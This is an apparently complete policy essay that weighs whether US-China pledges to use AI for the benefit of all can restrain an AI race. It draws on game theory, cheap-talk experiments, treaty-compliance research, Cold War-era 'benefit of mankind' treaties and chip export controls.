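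The United States and China have some shared and some conflicting interests in AI, so whether one should believe the other's pledge depends on what the other would gain by lying.

### A promise between two rivals

Suppose two states must each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without seeing the other's decision. If both restrain, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and take more risks without getting ahead. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented. The important assumption is that even a state that races alone would have preferred mutual restraint, perhaps because AI built in a hurry is dangerous to its builder.

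If the rival restrains itself with probability *p*, a state that restrains itself can expect 4*p*, and a state that races can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint does at least as well as racing only if *p* is at least 2/3. Two states that both want mutual restraint will therefore both race if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to restrain itself.

If a state promises restraint and its rival believes the promise, both hold back and neither has a reason to change course. Farrell and Rabin call such a promise self-committing, because the speaker will want to keep it if the listener believes it.

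The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that a dishonest state would make the same promise as an honest one. A state that means to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival restrains itself and only 2 if its rival races, so it also wants its rival to believe in mutual restraint. Aumann therefore concluded that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

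If the states also pledge to share benefits, and keep that pledge, a state that races alone hands over 1, which leaves it with 2 and gives the other state 1. Restraint is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, while racing is worth 2 whatever the rival does, so restraint pays if *p* is at least 1/3. A state that means to race also no longer gains by misleading its rival, because it gets 2 either way.

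Half of this improvement comes from the state's own willingness to share. A state that would share its winnings but expects nothing in return should restrain itself if *p* is at least 1/2, because sharing makes victory less tempting. But a state that has already won would rather keep what it promised to hand over, so the promise to share is also cheap talk unless something makes it hard to break.

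Restraint is much harder to achieve if the lone racer gets 5. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would race even if it completely trusted its rival's promise, so a pledge alone would not change what either state does. A large enough transfer could still change their behavior. If the lone racer handed over 1.5, it would keep 3.5, which is less than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint.

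| Game (4 each if both restrain, 2 each if both race) | Lone racer gets | The other gets | Lowest *p* at which restraint pays | Would-be racer's gain if the rival restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Winner hands over 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 0 | None | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, winner hands over 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

The game the two governments are playing depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that it is a prisoner's dilemma, but President Trump's remark that whoever wins the race "wins" suggests that he highly values winning alone.

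Rivals also deal with each other more than once. In his Nobel lecture, Aumann argued that repeated games can account for trust and cooperation even among selfish players. Suppose that each state in the prisoner's dilemma shows restraint for as long as the other does, and races forever after a breach. A state that cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. Restraint can last if each state gives the next round at least a third as much weight as the present one. That isn't very demanding, but each state also has to be able to see a breach, and there has to be a next round. Officials who expect the first country with artificial general intelligence to gain a permanent advantage may doubt that there will be a next round.

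The theory also offers a fairly charitable explanation for why the summit texts are vague. In a model Farrell and Rabin describe, a speaker wants to exaggerate a little, so the listener can't trust an exact figure. The listener can trust a rough one, because when the speaker can give only rough figures, any lie would have to be a bigger exaggeration than the speaker wants. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the vaguer a message has to be for the listener to believe it. The model is about sharing information, such as how worried a government is about AI, so it applies better to the Bletchley summit's warning about catastrophic harm than to promises about the future.

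### What happened in the laboratory

Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's objection was strong but suspected talk would help anyway. Charness tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students, who played ten rounds for small sums with anonymous, changing partners. One version of the game had the same 2/3 threshold as the example above. In some sessions, one player in each pair first told the other in a written note what he or she intended to do. Across three versions, both players made the cooperative choice 86% of the time with a note and 16% without one.

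Mutual cooperation fell sharply, to 38%, when senders had to make their choice before writing the note. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of notes promised cooperation, but both players cooperated only 2% of the time.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports an experiment in Manchester that gave Aumann's argument more support. In it, 160 people played games in which both players could announce their intentions at the same time. In a game where players could gain by misleading each other, these announcements raised mutual cooperation from 5.5% to only 18.5%. In a very similar game without that gain, they raised it from 2% to 70%. A kept pledge to share changes the example above in much the same way, so this is some evidence that sharing could make promises of restraint more believable.

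The two experiments are hard to reconcile completely. When Charness used the Manchester payoffs with one-way notes, mutual cooperation reached 84%, so the form of communication probably explains part of the difference. Summits look more like the less successful versions, because everyone speaks at once and both the United States and China had plans to lead in AI before they promised anything at Bletchley. Students playing for about ten dollars are a weak guide to governments, but the results at least show that people sometimes keep promises they could profitably break, though seldom in a prisoner's dilemma.

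### How words might bind without a court

A pledge may also change what a government stands to lose, because voters, opposition politicians and campaigners can quote it back at the leader who made it. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes campaigners who use international norms to strengthen a minority position at home. It argues that leaders also care about foreign opinion, partly because citizens judge their own government by what other countries think of it.

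The most detailed case of governments being held to their own statements comes from Europe. In the early 1990s most members of the European Community were reluctant to admit the formerly communist countries to their east. Several feared losing farm subsidies and regional aid, and the applicants had little bargaining power, since trade with them made up no more than about 5% of the members' external trade. Yet in 1998 the European Union opened membership talks with five of them. Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap* (2001), argues that supporters of enlargement shamed the others. The members had said for decades that their community was open to all European democracies, so they couldn't openly refuse without looking like hypocrites. He calls this use of shared principles for one's own ends rhetorical action. It silenced the reluctant governments' opposition without changing their interests.

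For this to work, a government must have endorsed the principle earlier, the principle must be clear enough to make excuses difficult, and the government must care about its standing in a community that shares the principle. Schimmelfennig admits he has no direct evidence of what the officials were thinking. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) returned to the idea in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* to explain the enlargement of the EU and NATO after 2022.

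The AI pledges meet only one of the requirements, an earlier endorsement. China tried something like rhetorical action in July 2024, when its UN ambassador used the language of a new resolution to argue against an American plan to restrict investment in Chinese AI. The United States went ahead with the rule that October. "For the good of all" was too vague to rule out the restriction, and Washington has little reason to worry about its reputation in Beijing. Still, the United States refused to sign in Paris and voted against China's slogan in 2018, which suggests that US officials think words can cause them trouble later.

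Norms can also spread gradually. Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour and divide its life into three stages. Campaigners persuade some governments to adopt it, others follow under social pressure, and eventually people take it for granted. The second stage rarely begins before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Only 20 states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, but about 48 more did so in the next 20 years.

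The 87 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration make up well over a third of the world's states. But there is no way to tell whether a country has adopted the idea that AI should serve everyone, whereas historians of suffrage could count the countries where women could vote. Finnemore and Sikkink also report that clear and specific norms tend to be more effective, and that some countries matter more than others. The norm against landmines spread without the United States, but a norm of restraint in AI would achieve little if either the United States or China stayed out.

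### Hypocrisy and easy promises

In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that rulers have long endorsed the principle that states should stay out of one another's internal affairs, and have broken it whenever it suited them. Both the principle and the interference survived, a pattern he called organised hypocrisy. The pattern persists because rulers answer to audiences with conflicting demands, and because no authority above them can settle which principle applies.

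His account fits the events of 2023 rather well, since both governments tightened their export controls months before they signed the Bletchley Declaration. Defenders of norms would reply that a government that justifies a breach has at least recognised the rule. Finnemore and Sikkink make this point about American explanations for keeping landmines in Korea. But hypocrites also justify their breaches, so justifications can't settle the argument. A government that gave up something valuable because of a pledge would be much better evidence for a norm.

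Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give a less cynical reason for doubt. They accept that governments keep most of their treaties, but think this is because most treaties require "only modest departures" from what the governments would have done anyway. They compare such governments to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

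A treaty is deep, in their terms, if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Countries can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so deterring them takes a greater punishment. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty, an ambitious agreement of the 1920s to limit warships. Japan broke it systematically, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

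Lawyers such as Abram and Antonia Chayes were more hopeful. They thought governments usually break treaties because the wording is unclear or because they lack the means to comply, and that advice and openness work better than punishment. That may well be right for a poor country struggling to meet a technical standard. It seems less likely for a rival that expects to gain by cheating, although openness would help there too. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements, including the arms cuts at the end of the Cold War, had little enforcement, but they suspect the collapse of the Soviet system explains those.

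The AI pledges are very shallow, in the sense that a government can fulfil almost all of them without changing its plans. Even if a government kept every one, that would be little evidence that it would keep a promise to delay its best model.

### What governments did after signing

No study has followed governments' behaviour after they endorsed AI pledges, so the best evidence comes from human rights treaties. These are legally binding, unlike the summit declarations, but most are barely enforced.

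Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared the records of 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records. But after controlling for influences such as wealth, war and democracy, she found no treaty reliably associated with better practices and several that seemed to be associated with worse ones. By her count, 47% of the countries with the most recorded acts of genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, compared with 50% of those with none. She later wrote that countries inside and outside the Convention against Torture had, on average, nearly indistinguishable torture records. The exception was full democracies, where ratification was associated with better practices.

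One possible explanation is that ratifying a treaty relieves the pressure on a government to change its behavior. The government gets praise for its position, and few people check what it does next. If AI pledges work this way, they could do some harm by letting a government answer its critics by signing a pledge instead of changing what it does.

But governments choose which treaties to join, which makes the numbers hard to interpret. A government that already treats prisoners well can ratify a treaty against torture without changing its behavior, which makes the treaty look effective. The treaty can also look harmful, because some governments may ratify it in response to criticism for torture. Hathaway acknowledged that countries with worse practices may be more eager to ratify, and that outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

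Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), combined statistics with case studies and reached a more encouraging conclusion, that ratification improves practices on average. To reduce the selection problem, she modelled governments' decisions to ratify separately from what they did afterwards. She attributes the pressure mostly to people inside the country who have a stake in the rights concerned and use the treaty in court, in parliament and in protests.

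*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* describes a "paradox of empty promises", in which governments often ratify human rights treaties as mere window dressing, but pressure from civil society improves what they do. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) add in *Justice Lost!* that these treaties seem to work best in stable or consolidating democracies and where activists are strong, and may fail with the worst abusers. The choice of method probably also affects the answer. Hug and Wegmann (2012) note that case studies tend to find that campaigners have a lot of influence, while statistical studies give more mixed results.

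An AI pledge differs from these treaties in ways that could strengthen or weaken it. States have little reason to police a government that tortures its own citizens, because the torture does them no direct harm, whereas the United States and China have strong reasons to watch each other's AI. But a government that slows its AI development might fall behind a rival, which isn't a risk when a government stops torturing people.

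### What an AI pledge would need

A pledge is most likely to work with leaders who would rather see both countries show restraint than win alone. Fear of an AI that escapes control should make leaders more inclined to prefer this, because it makes being ahead alone less valuable. A convincing joint account of the dangers, which the UN's scientific panel could help write, may therefore do more for restraint than another promise of benefits. This is consistent with Zhang and Dafoe's survey, in which the warning about catastrophe worked better than the appeal to common humanity.

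A promise to share would need to specify an amount. Because a winner can change its mind, a state would be more believable if it also gave something up before the outcome was known, for instance by paying for computing centres that other countries own. Neither Xi's training places nor the American export packages go that far. Both offers are also aimed mainly at third countries, whereas in the game the rival needs compensation.

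The other side must be able to see whether a government has kept its word. Hathaway contrasts human rights treaties with an International Monetary Fund rule against certain currency restrictions. Information about compliance with that rule is easy to obtain, and Simmons found that the rule significantly affected governments' behaviour. Outsiders can count training places or computing centres fairly easily, but would find it much harder to tell whether a secret laboratory had slowed down.

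An unenforced pledge also needs someone who cares enough to complain when it is broken. American voters and courts can put pressure on their government, but a voter who worries about AI has no particular reason to defend a foreigner's share of its benefits. Beijing doesn't allow independent campaigns of the kind Simmons describes. The countries that both governments are trying to recruit as partners may be the most promising source of pressure, because they can ask for what the pledges offered and do business elsewhere if they don't get it.

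The difference between the two kinds of note in Barcelona suggests that new promises would be more believable if they concerned decisions neither government had yet made. Starting small would also help. If both governments agreed to report one kind of AI accident for a year, a breach by one would do the other little harm, and the other could stop reporting in return. After a few years of honest reports, each would have a better reason than a signed pledge to think the other was more than two-thirds likely to show restraint.

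## Did earlier benefit-of-mankind clauses restrain rivalry?

Between 1953 and 1982, governments promised to use nuclear energy, Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed for the good of mankind. Enough time has passed to judge whether these promises restrained rivalry. In three of the four cases, the promise is part of a binding treaty that also contains much more specific rules, so it is possible to ask whether any restraint came from the promise or from the rules.

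### Atoms for Peace

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly that atomic energy could become "a great boon, for the benefit of all mankind" if governments reversed the build-up of nuclear weapons. The United States had carried out 42 nuclear tests since July 1945, and the Soviet Union had set off a device involving thermonuclear reactions, which power hydrogen bombs.

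The president proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency, which would store it and allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity, especially in "power-starved areas". He hoped this would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, though he said in the same speech that the American stockpile "increases daily". He did not name an amount, expected the first contributions to be small, and thought it an advantage that the plan could start without an agreement on worldwide inspection.

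Two days later Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Russians and still improve its relative position. He may well have been sincere about mankind, but he was also proposing a limit that would have set the Soviet Union back more than the United States.

The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it never became a major bank for nuclear material. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and the Soviet Union offered 50, but most countries that wanted a reactor preferred to deal directly with a supplier.

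Meanwhile the American arsenal grew about 20-fold in ten years. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, compiled by the environmental group NRDC, estimates 1,436 warheads for 1953. The official count for 1963, in the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), is 28,133. Most of this growth came under Eisenhower. Kristensen, in *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Secrecy And Confusion*, puts the stockpile at fewer than 1,500 when he took office and nearly 20,000 when he left in 1961. The number peaked at 31,255 in 1967 and had fallen to 3,748 by 2023, but later arms-control treaties and the end of the Cold War explain that decline much better than Eisenhower's 1953 speech does.

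Eisenhower had never promised to stop building bombs, so he did not break a promise here. The programme also did much of what he had said it would do, since many countries received research reactors, medical isotopes and training. It shared the technology fairly generously but did not slow the race between the two countries that led in it.

The sharing also helped India build a bomb. Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply its heavy water under Atoms for Peace, according to the Nuclear Museum. India promised Canada that the reactor and its products would serve "peaceful purposes only", as quoted by Abraham and Ramana. It made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water.

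Neither supplier had a good way to check. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards as lax. Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), an American diplomatic cable from the day of India's test, reports that Canada's nuclear regulator had concluded by 1972 that material could easily be diverted and the loss passed off as scrap or processing waste. That day, 18 May 1974, India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Washington had warned India four years earlier that it would not accept that description. But a "peaceful" nuclear explosive works the same way as a bomb, so India could claim to have kept its word.

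Supplier countries reacted by agreeing on stricter export rules. By then, the IAEA was inspecting civilian nuclear sites under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Eisenhower had proposed an agency that could start without a full inspection system, but it has contributed most to restraint through its inspections.

### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union had claimed nothing, but each maintained what the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) calls a "basis of claim", meaning it kept the option of claiming territory later.

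The superpowers also competed for prestige in Antarctica. Beck quotes an official American paper that described science as "the shield behind which these activities are carried out". Its author thought uncommitted countries were watching whether the United States could lead an effort there that would "benefit all mankind". American officials were therefore using the language of universal benefit to compete with the Soviet Union at about the time the two countries agreed on limits.

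Twelve countries signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. In the preamble, printed in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), they recognise that it is "in the interest of all mankind" for people to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes, and for it never to become "the scene or object of international discord". The articles that follow are much more concrete:

- The parties may not build military bases, hold manoeuvres or test weapons, although soldiers may help with research.
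- They may not set off nuclear explosions or dump radioactive waste.
- No country has to give up its claim, but nothing it does under the treaty can strengthen that claim, and nobody may make a new one.
- Parties that do substantial research there can send observers to any station, ship or aircraft in Antarctica, with complete freedom of access "at any time".
- Each party must tell the others in advance about its expeditions, its stations and any soldiers it sends.

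The parties do not owe one another a share of anything except scientific results, which they exchange as far as is practicable.

These rules have held up well. Argentina and Britain fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982 without extending it into the treaty area, which starts at 60 degrees south. In 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining as well. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) counted 56 parties. One weak point is dual-use technology. Several countries run satellite ground stations in Antarctica that could also serve their armed forces, and an observer visiting a station may not be able to tell whether it does.

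The treaty was probably not the only reason for the peace. Antarctica is remote and extremely cold, nobody could mine it at a profit, and a base there would have added little to either superpower's defences. Still, the freeze on claims was a clever solution to a dispute that had already led to shooting, because it let each government tell its citizens that it had surrendered nothing.

### Outer space

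The space race resembled the AI rivalry more closely, because both superpowers openly wanted to be first. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person in 1961. President Kennedy then committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade.

In October 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution calling on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and in December it unanimously adopted another setting out legal principles for space. Like the Assembly's resolutions on AI today, neither was binding. But just over three years later, on 27 January 1967, governments signed a treaty that turned much of the two resolutions' content into law. This is the best precedent for hoping that the AI resolutions will lead to binding rules.

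Article I of the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (copy held by the US Federal Aviation Administration) requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries" and describes space as "the province of all mankind". Neither phrase includes a duty to share profits or technology. Article II prohibits any country from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or elsewhere in space. Article IV bars states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit and from building military bases on the Moon. States may still send missiles through space toward a target and fly spy satellites, both of which mattered far more to the superpowers in 1967 than the activities the treaty banned.

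The Moon race went on. American astronauts landed in July 1969, less than two years after the treaty came into force, and left a plaque with the words "We came in peace for all mankind". They also planted an American flag. That November, Congress passed a law requiring later crews to do the same, but specified that the flag was a symbolic gesture and not a claim of sovereignty. The treaty had therefore affected what a country could gain by winning the race. A Soviet official who expected to lose at least did not have to fear that the Moon would become American territory.

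There is little sign that the treaty slowed the space race, even though it reduced what the runner-up stood to lose. NASA's spending had already peaked in 1966, and the Soviet Union kept trying to launch its giant Moon rocket until 1972. The contest was mostly about prestige, which the two countries could not share.

The US State Department's page on the treaty, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), cites the joint crewed missions that followed. The best known is the 1975 docking of an American and a Soviet spacecraft. Relations between the two countries had improved overall by then, so it is hard to know how much the treaty contributed.

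As far as anyone knows, no country has put a nuclear weapon in orbit since 1967, though the Soviet Union came close. From 1969 it deployed a missile that could send a warhead part of the way around the Earth and bring it down before it completed an orbit. American officials decided that this did not breach the ban. In February 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit. Russia denied it and two months later vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

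Governments had much less success when they tried to give the universal phrase economic content. The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its parties to set up an international system for exploiting them once that becomes possible. According to Space Hubs Africa's *International Collaboration*, the agreement did not get the five ratifications it needed until 1984. UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 17 parties at the start of 2025, compared with 116 for the Outer Space Treaty. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Moon Agreement.

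In April 2020, President Trump rejected the idea behind the Moon Agreement. His order, *Encouraging International Support for the Recovery and Use of Space Resources*, states that the United States does not view space "as a global commons" and that Americans should have the right to extract and use its resources. It also instructs the secretary of state to object whenever anyone treats the agreement as customary law.

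Goehring (2021), in *Why Isn't Outer Space a Global Commons*, argues that "global commons" has more than one legitimate meaning. On one common reading, it is a place that everyone may enter and nobody owns, which is close to what the United States accepted in 1967. On another, people who take something from it owe the rest of humanity a share, which the United States has never accepted for space. The US position has therefore changed less than the order's wording suggests. It has not softened since. At the 65th session of the Legal Subcommittee of the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, in 2026, the American delegate said that no further binding agreements on the fundamental issues were needed.

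### The deep seabed

The common heritage of mankind is the legal principle that an area or resource belongs to humanity as a whole and that everyone must share in the benefits. It became well known in 1967, when Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed it for the seabed beyond any country's control. Potato-sized lumps of rock cover parts of this seabed and contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Pardo feared that the few countries with the necessary technology would take the metals and fill the seabed with weapons.

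In 1970 the General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind by 108 votes to 0, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour. Disputes began when states negotiated what the phrase would require. The main one was between rich countries, whose companies hoped to mine the seabed, and poor countries, which saw the principle as their protection. *The Common Heritage of Mankind* (van Zyi, 1993) describes the two sides in much the same way.

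The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 states the principle in a single sentence: "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind." The "Area" is the international seabed. The surrounding articles, in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, are far more demanding than anything in the space treaty. States and companies may acquire rights to the minerals only through an International Seabed Authority, which acts for mankind. The Authority must provide for the "equitable sharing" of the economic benefits and promote the transfer of mining technology to developing countries.

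An annex contained the most contentious details. A company applying to mine had to survey an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would keep half of it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The applicant also had to offer its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms. President Reagan refused to sign. His objections included the compulsory transfer of technology and limits on how much companies could mine. Most other industrial countries stayed out as well.

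A 1994 revision removed the compulsory transfers and the production limits, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most rich countries then accepted the system. President Clinton sent the Convention to the Senate, which has never approved it. The benefit-sharing rule has survived, but in more than 30 years the Authority has had no mining revenue to share, because it has not authorised any commercial mining. The rules are only part of the reason. Van Zyi correctly predicted in 1993 that easy recovery of the metals was still many years away.

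In April 2025, the United States went from staying outside the system to competing with it. President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, and presented this partly as a way to counter China's influence over seabed minerals. The legal basis is a 1980 law that Congress intended as a stopgap until a treaty replaced it. Because the United States never joined the Convention, American companies can still apply to their own government for permits under that law, as the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) explains.

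The leading applicant is the American subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. It wants to work in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, which the Authority considers to be under its jurisdiction. The US ocean agency, NOAA, has certified the subsidiary's application to explore there, a step towards a licence. The Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued on 30 September 2026, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see. In June, Schuler (2026) reported in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that a second company had passed an earlier stage.

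The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, told G20 energy ministers in September that deep-sea mining permits could come within months (Gleason, 2026, *US aims to issue deep-sea mining permits within months*). Marine Technology News reported in November that The Metals Company expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit (*The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

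The common heritage principle does not apply to the deep-sea mining leases that the United States sold in November, which cover American federal waters. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million for the 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. The area is off American Samoa, and the sale took place days after a court ruled against the process, according to *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (Euronews, 2026).

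The Convention could still make a US permit for the international seabed less useful. Its roughly 170 parties have agreed not to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its system, so a smelter in one of those countries might hesitate to buy minerals mined under a US permit. China has condemned the American policy as a violation of international law, but both governments seem to value the Convention most when it suits them. China has an interest in the existing system because it sponsors more exploration contracts with the Authority than any other country. Yet it rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea by a tribunal set up under the same Convention.

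### Did the bans or the wording do the work?

| Case | Words about mankind | Obligations beside them | Way to check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | "for the benefit of all mankind" | None on the nuclear powers' weapons; recipients promised peaceful use | Weak at first | About 20 times as many US warheads in ten years; India's 1974 test |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | "in the interest of all mankind" | No bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions or new claims | Inspection at any time | The bans held |
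| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | "the province of all mankind" | No sovereignty; no nuclear weapons in orbit | Visits to bases on the Moon, but no inspection of satellites | No known breach; the Moon race continued |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | "common heritage of mankind" | Mining only through the Authority; shared revenue and technology | The Authority supervises its contractors | The US stayed out and now runs its own permit process |

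One explanation for this pattern is that rivals held back when a text prohibited something specific, others could see whether they complied, and they gave up little by complying. This fits the most and least successful cases well. The Antarctic bans met all three conditions. Under Atoms for Peace, which didn't limit them, the superpowers built thousands of the weapons they most wanted.

The ban on weapons in orbit seems to have lasted for almost 60 years, even though no inspector has the right to look inside a satellite. Neither superpower gave up much, because an orbiting bomb passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to control and maintain than a missile on the ground. India's promise was equally hard to check, but India had a lot to gain by breaking it. These cases suggest that governments can do without inspectors mainly when nobody has much to gain by cheating.

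Restraint does not strictly require low stakes either. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which mattered to both armies. They eliminated 2,692 of them, while inspectors from each country visited the other's sites. Good inspection and a sacrifice by both sides seem to have made the agreement work despite the high stakes, at least until the United States withdrew in 2019 and accused Russia of cheating.

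Another explanation is that the words about mankind helped governments accept the bans. This is plausible for Antarctica, where a claimant could tell voters that it had frozen its claim for everyone's sake rather than given way to Argentina or Britain. It also fits the space treaty. Most of the countries that joined had no rockets and could not have put a bomb in orbit, but the promise that space would benefit all countries "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development" gave them a reason to support rules that two superpowers had largely written.

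But the same kind of language appears in the failures, so it cannot have been enough to restrain rivalry. In the seabed negotiations it may even have made agreement harder. The United States had voted for the phrase "common heritage" when it carried no obligations, but poorer countries could then use it to demand revenue and technology, and the United States decided that they were asking for too much. In Antarctica, most of the claimants would not have signed the treaty containing the bans without the article that protected existing claims. The treaty's first line about mankind mattered less, and the twelve governments would probably have signed without it.

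The first explanation is therefore better, though the wording helped modestly where it required no great sacrifice. Four cases cannot prove this, and the reasoning could become circular if we assume the stakes were low wherever a ban survived. In Antarctica, for example, the stakes looked higher to the people at Hope Bay than they do now.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Antarctica, space and the deep seabed are outside national borders, and hardly anyone was earning money from them when governments wrote the rules. AI chips and models already have owners and sit in data centres on national territory. To treat the best models as the common heritage of mankind, the United States and China would have to take something valuable from their own companies. The United States would not accept that principle even for deep-seabed minerals, which no company had yet mined at a profit.

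AI also has immediate value. Technology companies are investing heavily because they expect it to be profitable, and armed forces already use it. Limiting the most capable models would be more like limiting nuclear missiles in 1960 than banning military bases in Antarctica.

In the Cold War, governments built the bombs and the Moon rockets themselves, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. This difference may be easier to deal with, because Article VI of the space treaty already makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision". Two governments could adopt the same rule for AI developers. The United States is not close to doing so, since Trump's order of June 2026 on testing advanced models rules out compulsory licences. China already requires its companies to register AI services before offering them to the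 public, but it uses registration partly for censorship and does not have to answer to other countries for it.

The slowness of treaties is a bigger problem. The Antarctic Treaty let a party call for a general review after 30 years. The space treaty took just over three years from resolution to signature, while the seabed rules took 27 years from Pardo's speech to entry into force. AI supercomputers have been improving so quickly that even a treaty negotiated as fast as the space treaty would cover machines about 16 times as powerful as those its drafters had in mind. A ban on a particular use might last longer than a rule that names a model size or test score, which could be out of date before it took effect.

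AI pledges are also harder to verify. An observer in Antarctica can recognise a gun or an airstrip, but the same data centre can run a chatbot, design a drug or search for ways into a foreign power grid. Large data centres are easy to find because they need buildings, chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could probably check a limit on computing power better than a limit on what a model can do. For verification, CIRUS is the closest parallel among the four cases. India received a general-purpose research reactor and gave a sincere-sounding promise about its use, and the suppliers had no reliable way of knowing what happened inside. A country that gives away computing power or model weights for the benefit of mankind takes a similar risk.

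The successful bans also came early, which AI negotiators could copy. No country had a nuclear weapon in orbit or a missile base in Antarctica when it agreed not to, so no general or company had to give one up. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a ban on something that neither the United States nor China relies on and that both have reason to fear. Dario Amodei proposed such a ban to the Security Council, on using AI to develop biological weapons. It would be hard to verify, but the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit succeeded despite the same difficulty.

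The Law of the Sea Convention was more specific than any of the AI pledges about what seabed miners would have to share and how. This was a large part of why the United States, which had the most advanced mining technology, refused to join. The governments that drafted the AI texts have so far avoided this problem by leaving such details out.

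## What do chip export controls show about the pledges?

While governments were promising that AI would benefit everyone, the United States and China were using export controls to keep some AI goods from each other. Export controls are rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software or technology to foreign buyers, or require a license for it.

If the pledges restrained either government, we would expect its officials to have eased some controls or exempted shared uses, and to have cited a pledge as one of their reasons. If the pledges had no such effect, we would expect the controls to follow security fears, trade disputes and money, though each side might defend its own controls as good for the world.

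### How to withhold a chip

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, and need more of them to run the models for users. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Because so few companies are involved, a government with influence over them can block a country from getting chips far more easily than from getting software, which people can copy.

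The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. BIS scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023 the main limit has been 4,800, with lower limits for some densely packed chips. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400 and stayed just under all of these limits.

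An exporter can apply for a licence to sell a chip above the limit. For China, BIS has mostly applied a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse. Officials can open a market by judging applications case by case instead, without changing the list of controlled chips.

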